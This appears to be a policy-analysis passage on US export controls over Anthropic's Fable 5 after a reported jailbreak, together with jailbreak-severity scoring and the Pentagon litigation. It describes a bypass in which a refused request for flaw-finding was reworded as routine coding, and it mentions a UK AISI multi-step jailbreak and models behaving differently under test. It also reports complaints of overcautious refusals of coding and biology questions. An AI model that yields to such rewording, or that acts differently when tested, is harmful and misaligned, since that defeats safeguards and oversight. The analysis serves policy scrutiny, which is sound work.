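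In the government's favour, Congress wrote section 4817 for "emerging" technologies, so it presumably expected the secretary to control technologies nobody could name in 2018. Congress also seems to have accepted the deemed-export rule over the years, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security. These are good arguments for letting Commerce control a model's parameters. They are weaker for controlling hosted access, because BIS had said for years that remote use was not an export.

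### The case for acting quickly

Officials had practical reasons not to wait for a public rule, which takes months to write. If Amazon's researchers could find a jailbreak, others could too, and an attacker might need only hours to use it. Officials could also reverse a mistaken suspension, but not a data theft or an attack on a hospital.

The government reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If officials had good evidence of this, a 90-minute deadline would be easy to defend. But Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Outside the administration, Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning" and agreed with the action, according to Steptoe.

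The urgency of the danger depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which Anthropic and the government dispute. A strong case for acting on Friday evening would not justify withholding an explanation for the next two weeks, because officials could have imposed the control first and then sent Anthropic written findings and the conditions for lifting it. Officials may have explained more in the daily meetings, but six days after the letter, members of Congress were still asking what those conditions were.

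The letter has also changed how other developers see the voluntary review. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers have now learned BIS can restrict a model's spread if they bypass the process in the June order. This supports critics who call the review a licensing system in practice, because a senior official directly linked export controls to participation.

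### Nationality, defenders and allies

Nationality is a poor guide to how dangerous a person is. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while the UK AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, would still have lost access to them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the deemed-export controls "just absurd". The government itself moved away from nationality on 26 June, allowing a French engineer at an approved company to use Mythos 5 but not an American at an unlisted one.

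The shutdown also took the models away from people who used them to fix software. More than a hundred security and technology executives asked the administration to lift the controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it. Many signatories work for companies that buy or sell AI, so they had a commercial interest in the outcome. But the interruption did harm defenders, because attackers could keep using other models and any flaws they had already found.

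Foreign politicians saw the controls as a warning about depending on American companies. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. The law professor Théodore Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that even if the controls were a mistake, nobody should read them as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since American customers lost the models too. But a hospital or bank choosing a supplier would still worry about losing access, whatever the reason. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers toward other suppliers, even inferior ones, and encourage other countries to develop their own.

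### Open-weight models

The June letter would have achieved little if Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, because Anthropic could not have recalled the copies. Publishing a model's weights also weakens the government's legal position, because the export regulations make an exception for widely distributed software.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Joe Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. For example, the government could act before publication, while the developer still holds the only copy. Export law covers a model's parameters more clearly than its other parts, so BIS could try to require a licence before an American developer released them. But BIS would first have to discover the danger, and the voluntary review reportedly exempts open-weight models. A ban on publication would also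 raise a strong form of the free-speech objection.

Controls on chips can still limit what people do with a model after its release. Running a large model for many users, or training it further, takes a lot of computing power. A foreign company that cannot buy enough advanced chips can serve fewer customers and will take longer to improve the model. But chip controls do little against a small group that already has the hardware to run one copy, and one copy may be enough to plan a cyberattack.

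Developers of closed models can also make it harder for rivals to copy them by distillation, for example by detecting networks of fake accounts. This could delay the next open-weight model with similar abilities. Developers can do this without a government order, which avoids the dispute over whether remote access is an export.

Export controls do not give the United States control over a model that a Chinese company trains and publishes in China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, which is hard to dispute once a model's parameters are published. Chip controls may still delay a foreign developer's next model by some months, giving defenders time to repair their software.

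## The disputed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and how severity is judged

Officials imposed the June export controls after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic has since accepted that the method worked, but it disagrees with the government about how much an attacker could have gained from it. Amazon's report, which might settle the question, is still unpublished.

### What Amazon found

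The fullest outside description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. Anthropic gave her a research paper on the bypass and asked for her opinion. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

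According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly known flaws and new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems. When the researchers reworded the request as ordinary programming work, Fable 5 helped, and they turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris argues that this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model that can fix flaws and test the repairs.

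Anthropic similarly says that Fable 5 identified several flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Moussouris says the scripts tested whether a repair had worked. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a common way to test a repair is to try the attack again.

Moussouris has long experience with software flaws, but Anthropic chose her as a reader and she campaigned to have the controls lifted. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

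The government has not published a technical assessment, so its concern is known mainly from unnamed sources. They told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, adds that the administration attributed the report to a "highly credible trusted partner".

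An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos set. Officials therefore seem to have worried more about the model behind the safeguards than about the particular flaws in the report. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

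Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it does not share the details. Fortune (2026) noted that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic about the problem. It is also unclear whether the five other companies found jailbreaks themselves or were reacting to Amazon's. CNAS reports that several companies' researchers had jailbroken the model but gives no details of their work.

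### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei argued in calls with officials that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak. Axios reported that Anthropic officials also said it did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. However, the company accepted in its 30 June post that the method had bypassed the safeguards. In its first public statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Anthropic described the flaws as few, minor and previously known.

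Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others. On 30 June it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws as Fable 5. It also said that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit, and named eight of them, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to the Mythos class.

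The argument behind this comparison is sound. A jailbreak proves that a safeguard failed, but the danger it adds depends on what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't do before. If an attacker can get the same answer from an older model that doesn't refuse, breaking into Fable 5 gains them very little.

CyberScoop reported that Moussouris and dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable". But she acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so the letter provides almost no evidence about what Amazon found.

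Anthropic's comparison also seems to have used flaws that were easy to find, and an easy test cannot separate a strong model from a weak one. If there were 20 simple flaws and both Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5 found them all, the models would tie even if Fable 5 were much better at finding difficult flaws. To learn whether the technique unlocked that ability, researchers would have to try it on flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it has not published such a test.

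The word "could" also doesn't show how often each model succeeds. It applies both to a model that finds a flaw once in 50 attempts and to one that finds it every time. The difference matters to an attacker who wants to scan thousands of programs, but Anthropic published no success rates. It also gave no separate results for the planted flaws, which are the fairer test because a model's training data may have included descriptions of the publicly known ones.

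The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's evidence is strongest for the exploit demonstration, because even Haiku 4.5 could produce it. For finding the flaws, the three models Anthropic named were all recent and capable. An official who thought GPT-5.5 was already too dangerous would not be reassured to learn that Fable 5 was no worse.

Anthropic ran the comparison itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale. Anyone with Amazon's code could easily check Anthropic's claim by running the same tests on the same public models, but the code is not public. Neither Amazon nor the government has publicly said that it accepts the result.

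### What CAISI is said to have concluded

On 30 June Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's statement is the closest thing to a government finding on the safeguards.

CAISI has not published its own account, but this is weak grounds for suspicion because the White House had told it in June to stop publishing assessments. The voluntary review framework doesn't require companies or officials to release the results of a review either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without a report, outsiders can't tell how long the researchers tried, whether they reproduced Amazon's technique, or whether they would have used the words "extraordinarily strong".

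The timing is also puzzling. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, wrote in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Officials may have made an exception for Fable 5, or CAISI may have done the work before the order began or after it ended.

If Anthropic's summary is accurate, CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards is the more important part, because Amazon got past those. It would suggest that the government's testers did not think Fable 5 was poorly protected in June. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and a test of their overall strength doesn't measure what an attacker gains by finding it.

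### From the safety margin to a universal jailbreak

Anthropic's classifiers sort requests about cybersecurity into four categories, as Anthropic explained after Fable 5 returned:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power system. Fable 5 should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits or finding flaws that other widely available models miss. Security professionals do this work legitimately, but Anthropic plans to block it in Fable 5 until it can better control who has access.
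- Low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Fable 5 should allow many of these requests, but it blocks a large fraction of them.
- Benign uses, such as debugging and fixing simple flaws. Fable 5 should allow these, though it sometimes blocks them by mistake.

The safety margin consists mostly of the low-risk requests that Fable 5 blocks anyway. A jailbreak that reaches only this margin gets an answer Anthropic would have been fairly comfortable giving. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, as distinct from a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. Under CNAS's definition of "universal", which is broader than Anthropic's, one piece of added text might work on requests about hacking, biological weapons and other unrelated subjects.

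Anthropic puts the Amazon finding in the margin. That classification fits the identification of flaws, as long as other models could find them too, but it fits the exploit demonstration less well. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks models from generating exploits automatically. If Fable 5 wrote a working exploit with little human help, the technique went beyond the margin, even if the exploit was trivial. Anthropic's classification is easier to accept if the researchers did most of the work by hand, as Moussouris's account suggests. Only the unpublished report would show which description is more accurate.

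Officials also had to consider whether a mild jailbreak meant that worse ones would follow. The wording of a harmless request had got past the classifier, and similar wording might have worked on a better-protected target. But a large safety margin is supposed to fail at its edge first, so Anthropic would expect a mild breach there even if the most dangerous behaviours were well guarded against.

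Evidence from other testers is mixed. According to CNAS, Anthropic disclosed in its documentation for Fable 5 that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to tasks that take the model many steps. This seems more worrying than anything publicly known about the Amazon finding, because a real cyberattack usually takes many steps. CNAS doesn't say how many behaviours the jailbreak unlocked, and Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

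Internal and external testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's figures in CyberScoop. That is a serious effort, but if skilled testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as three per 1,000 hours, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, equally skilled outsiders would find about 30 in 10,000 hours. The true rate could also be close to zero, but a product with hundreds of millions of users would probably attract far more than 1,000 hours of attempts.

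In an independent test in July, the research organisation FAR.AI measured what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. FAR.AI almost certainly tested Fable 5 with its new classifier, so the result doesn't show how the June version would have performed.

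The models that were so easily jailbroken had stayed on sale throughout June. The government's position is consistent if Fable 5's underlying model was much more dangerous than these models, because a rare breach of a very capable model can matter more than frequent breaches of a weaker one. The government would then need to show that the breach gave access to those stronger abilities, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't settle that question either.

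### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic argued on 30 June that the dispute had been harder to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. The company began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informative) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

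Under the draft, assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores. The table applies these criteria to the Amazon finding, using only public information. The scores in the last column are estimates that neither Amazon nor the government has endorsed.

| Criterion | What it measures | Public evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Anthropic says weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero or close to it, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
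| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on; a single vulnerability scores zero | It worked on several flaws, with one exploit demonstration | Above zero, but the range of flaws is unknown |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack | The wording was simple, but several manual steps followed | Probably low to middling; nobody has published the time or number of attempts |
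| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Amazon reported it privately, and Moussouris described it in public within days | Possibly low on 11 June, high a few days later |

The score for capability gain matters most, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the finding CJS-0. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon finding was therefore informative at most, however broad or easy it was. But if an independent tester found even a small gain, the other three scores would count, and the level could rise.

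This rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new is seldom urgent. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which published the draft after the dispute and had based its defence on the same point. The draft names no independent body to do the scoring, so a developer could choose the baseline, run the comparison and report a score of zero.

The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw just before then, the attacker would have gained an enormous advantage. The same discovery today would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK notes that the model's behaviour is the same in both cases. A severity score therefore needs a date, and a jailbreak that nobody fixes can become less severe because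 other models gain the same capabilities.

Another difficulty is that adding the scores could rank a mild, widely known technique above one that gives a single skilled team a devastating new ability. The first might score 1, 3, 3 and 3, for a total of 10, and the second 4, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 6. The draft partly deals with this by letting assessors raise, but never lower, the final level. They might raise it if a jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely deployed software, combined dangerously with another jailbreak, or would take a long time to fix.

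That last reason is relevant here because Moussouris wrote in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour Amazon had reported. An official who believed her might have raised the score, although she was arguing for leaving the model alone. Anthropic then took less than three weeks to train a classifier to block the behaviour.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released the first version of a framework for rating jailbreaks, which is open for comment until 21 December. Kumari's *Explained* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the forum's members. The framework gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. Support from several rival developers makes it more likely that companies will describe jailbreaks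 in the same terms, though they could still disagree about the scores.

CNAS proposes that the government do this work instead. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from different companies. They would then judge four things:

- how many kinds of request it works on;
- whether it works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long independent task;
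- how dangerous the answers are;
- how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

This would address the main weaknesses in Anthropic's comparison, because someone other than the developer would run it. Testing variants would also give officials some evidence of whether a mild finding was likely to lead to worse ones. But it would take time, and CAISI has few resources. Officials who feared an attack that weekend might still have restricted the model first and finished the scoring later.

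Outside researchers can now also report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, they aren't paid, but they don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and can publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. They can also tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. If Amazon's researchers had worked on these terms, the public might have been able to read their report by now.

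### What a 99% block rate means

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. If the figure is exactly 99% and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is about 10% with ten attempts, about 63% with 100, and over 99% with 500.

Independent testers have published comparable figures for other models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November, the estimate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 76% of the time against Astra and almost always against Neon.

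Attempts are rarely independent, though. A 1% failure rate could mean that every wording has a 1% chance of working each time, or that one wording in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, someone who repeats a single wording 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, but someone who finds the wording that works can reuse and share it. Gray Swan also found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first.

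Getting one answer past the classifier does not amount to an attack. Suppose an attacker needs five answers that the classifier should block. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of getting at least five through is about 0.3%. With 500 attempts, it rises to about 56%. In this case, the risk depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes and whether anyone notices them.

In June, Anthropic added another layer of monitoring, in which Claude assesses after each response whether the conversation was potentially harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. At the 78% rate, an attacker who needed three potentially harmful conversations would have about a 1% chance of avoiding a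 flag in all of them, if flags were independent. But a wording that evades the classifier might evade the self-assessment too, and a flag helps only if someone acts on it in time.

To judge harm from these figures, an official would also need to know what the answers contain, what the attacker could get elsewhere, and what defences the target has. Anthropic says that in the few cases where the Amazon technique still works, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. If so, the technique would do little damage even if an attacker had a 63% chance of getting an answer. But a 1% chance might be too high for a technique that unlocked expert-level attacks.

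Anthropic acknowledges that the new, stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it has not said by how much. If the increase were one percentage point, the classifier would block about one more request a day for a programmer who sent 100 harmless ones, and about 1,000 more a day for a company with 1,000 such programmers.

Soon after Fable 5 returned, users complained that it restricted coding tasks and refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints probably concern other safeguards, since the new classifier targets a cyber technique. Moussouris wrote in July that "trigger-happy guardrails" were blocking defenders while adversaries kept working. She may have a commercial interest, since her company sells help with managing software flaws, but Anthropic also concedes that the safeguards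 hinder some legitimate work.

When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is among the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. If that is right, blocking requests about simple flaws does little to hinder either defenders or attackers. Defenders lose more when their flaws are difficult ones that Opus 4.8 would miss.

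## Political influence on security judgements

Elected leaders have to decide how much risk a country should accept, because nobody can calculate that from a jailbreak's severity score. Tolerating more danger from cyberattacks to keep ahead of China is a legitimate political decision for a president, and so is slowing American developers down to reduce that danger. It is not legitimate for officials to change a technical finding to fit the decision they want, or to use a security power to punish an opponent.

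### Where politics can enter

| Decision | Legitimate political choice | Distortion or punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | Accepting more risk in return for faster progress | Moving the threshold after learning whose model crosses it |
| Choosing which model to examine | Starting with the most capable or most widely used | Examining a critic's model and ignoring a supporter's equally capable one |
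| Giving partners early access | Putting hospitals before retailers | Putting donors before everyone else |
| Controlling the evaluators | Setting their budget and priorities | Dismissing them over an unwelcome result |
| Publishing results | Withholding details that would help attackers | Releasing only the results that suit the government |

The outcome of a decision often doesn't show whether politics influenced it. Suppose 40 power companies apply for early access to a model that finds software flaws, and officials can accept 20. Half the applicants are in states run by the president's party, and they get 16 of the 20 places. If officials had chosen at random, a result at least that favourable to the president's party would occur only about once in 5,500 selections. But officials might have favoured the companies with the most customers, and those companies might happen to be in the states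 run by the president's party. Outsiders would need the selection criteria and the list of applicants to tell which explanation is right, and the framework that governs early access is unpublished.

Other, hypothetical cases would be harder to excuse. If both parties' national committees asked for the model before an election to protect their email, and officials accepted only one, that party could fix its own systems and also look for flaws in software its opponent uses. Officials could do similar damage by leaving a hostile newspaper off the list. In either case, controlling who gets a model first would be enough, without falsifying any test results.

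### The dispute over military uses

The fullest public record of politics in a security judgement about an AI company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued, so the government had to hand over internal documents. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

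American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, the company's terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

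The Pentagon's position also rested on the principle that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this principle and argues that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even without intending sabotage. The concern is serious, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work. The institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in one of the two lawsuits.

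Up to this point, the Pentagon and Anthropic had an ordinary contract disagreement, in which the Pentagon could buy from another company and Anthropic could decline to sell.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or compromised. But he said that if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

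Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies that depended on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

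### The Pentagon's reasons and the two laws

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the case in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto". He also warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

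Michael cited in particular an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified this as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither side disputes that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael also complained that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

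Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March, using two laws with similar wording.

| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protects national security systems in military procurement | Protects the supply chains of federal agencies; passed in 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
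| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Neither law allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Section 3252, for example, allowed him to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, but not to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its accounts department.

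### Two courts, two conclusions

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government from enforcing Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

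In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed a financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI suppliers during an active conflict.

In her final ruling in August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and misused section 3252. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic had submitted unrebutted evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version first, and that many other suppliers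 could also hide something in an update.

Testing would not remove the risk completely, since a model can behave differently when it detects a test, but this is true of every developer's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read section 4713 much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating the product. The Pentagon also needs new versions of Claude, so controlling the version it already has could not fully protect it. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusion that the narrower law did not apply.

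Under Katsas's reading, every leading developer manipulates its product, because each trains its models to refuse some requests. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that even an ordinary online software company could qualify because it can cut off customers who don't pay. The secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), courts ask only whether his determination was reasonable, and they resolve legal ambiguities in the government's favour when national security is involved. This gives a secretary a lot of freedom to choose which supplier to designate.

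Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Republican presidents nominated all three judges, so the split was not along party lines. George H. W. Bush nominated Henderson, and Trump nominated the two judges in the majority, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

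The courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic, and the different wording of the two laws doesn't explain why. Lin concluded that the company's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. The D.C. Circuit found no causal link and concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. It noted that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without punishment and that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

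Good evidence supports each account. Hegseth tied his ultimatum to the contract and issued it two days before Amodei publicly refused, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. But the memorandum lists Anthropic's conduct in the press as a reason for the higher risk, and a ban on contractors' unrelated business would not make a military system safer. The refusal probably caused the break, but the tone and breadth of the response look more like punishment than a security measure.

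The two sides also disputed how much the response had cost Anthropic. The company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit was sceptical because Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. But much of that growth came after Lin had blocked the wider bans, so it doesn't show how those bans would have affected the company.

At the start of December 2026, the section 4713 designation remained in force, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The decision did not restore Trump's ban across the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*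 (2026).

Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request for the full court to rehear the case (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had apparently not yet decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

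### Was the June directive retaliation too?

On 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Nine days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether the administration was punishing Anthropic again.

In both cases, officials gave few reasons and chose a remedy much broader than the danger they had described. In June, they also left other developers' models on sale, including some that testers jailbroke cheaply the following month. Because the government had already used one security power against a critic, it doesn't get the benefit of the doubt it might otherwise have received.

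But there is substantial evidence against retaliation. The warning came from Amazon, and several other companies also called officials. The government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment, which seems unlikely if officials wanted an excuse to ban it. The White House had been discussing joint work on Mythos with Anthropic since April. Two weeks after the directive, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon just as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed. The published accounts of the Commerce letter contain nothing like the insults of February.

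The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had a new classifier and had agreed to work with officials, but such a quick settlement is compatible with either a security or a political motive. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought officials might well have settled quietly with Anthropic once they had punished it in public.

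Some critics of the directive concede that another administration might have done the same. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat with no obvious reason to help Trump punish a company, supported the directive. This suggests that the reported danger could have persuaded someone with no grudge, though it doesn't prove that officials acted for good reasons.

The public evidence doesn't establish that the June directive was retaliation. The Pentagon dispute may still have made officials who had spent months fighting Anthropic less likely to trust Amodei's assurance that the jailbreak was narrow, even if they had no wish to punish him. That would be hard to prove without the officials' emails and drafts. Anthropic didn't sue over the directive, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the law under which Lin examined the Pentagon's internal record.

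### Pressure towards leniency

Politics can also make the government too lenient. Trump was due to sign an order on the security of frontier models on 21 May 2026 but declined, reportedly after David Sacks objected. Sacks, a venture capitalist, is Trump's former AI czar and still advises him on technology. On 2 June Trump signed a narrower order, Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary review.

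The stated concern in May was that the policy could weaken America's lead in AI. If Trump weighed that against the danger and preferred less oversight, he made the kind of choice presidents are elected to make. Sacks may also have been right that a heavier review would do more harm than good. The process still raises a concern about unequal access, because someone from the investment world could apparently help stop an order at the last moment, while people who might suffer from a weak review had no comparable opportunity. It is not known which argument persuaded Trump.

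Sacks later defended the administration's handling of Fable 5. His two positions are consistent if he opposes general rules but supports action against a specific danger. They are also consistent if he wanted light regulation for the industry but strict treatment of Anthropic. His public statements don't show which explanation is right.

Courts are a poor check on leniency. A company whose product is blocked has a reason to sue and can show what it lost, but no company is in that position when a president declines to sign an order. If a hospital then suffers a cyberattack that a stricter review might have prevented, it would struggle to prove the connection, and it probably couldn't sue the president over the decision. Independent evaluators are therefore especially important when political pressure favors approving a model.

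### CAISI's money, leadership and independence

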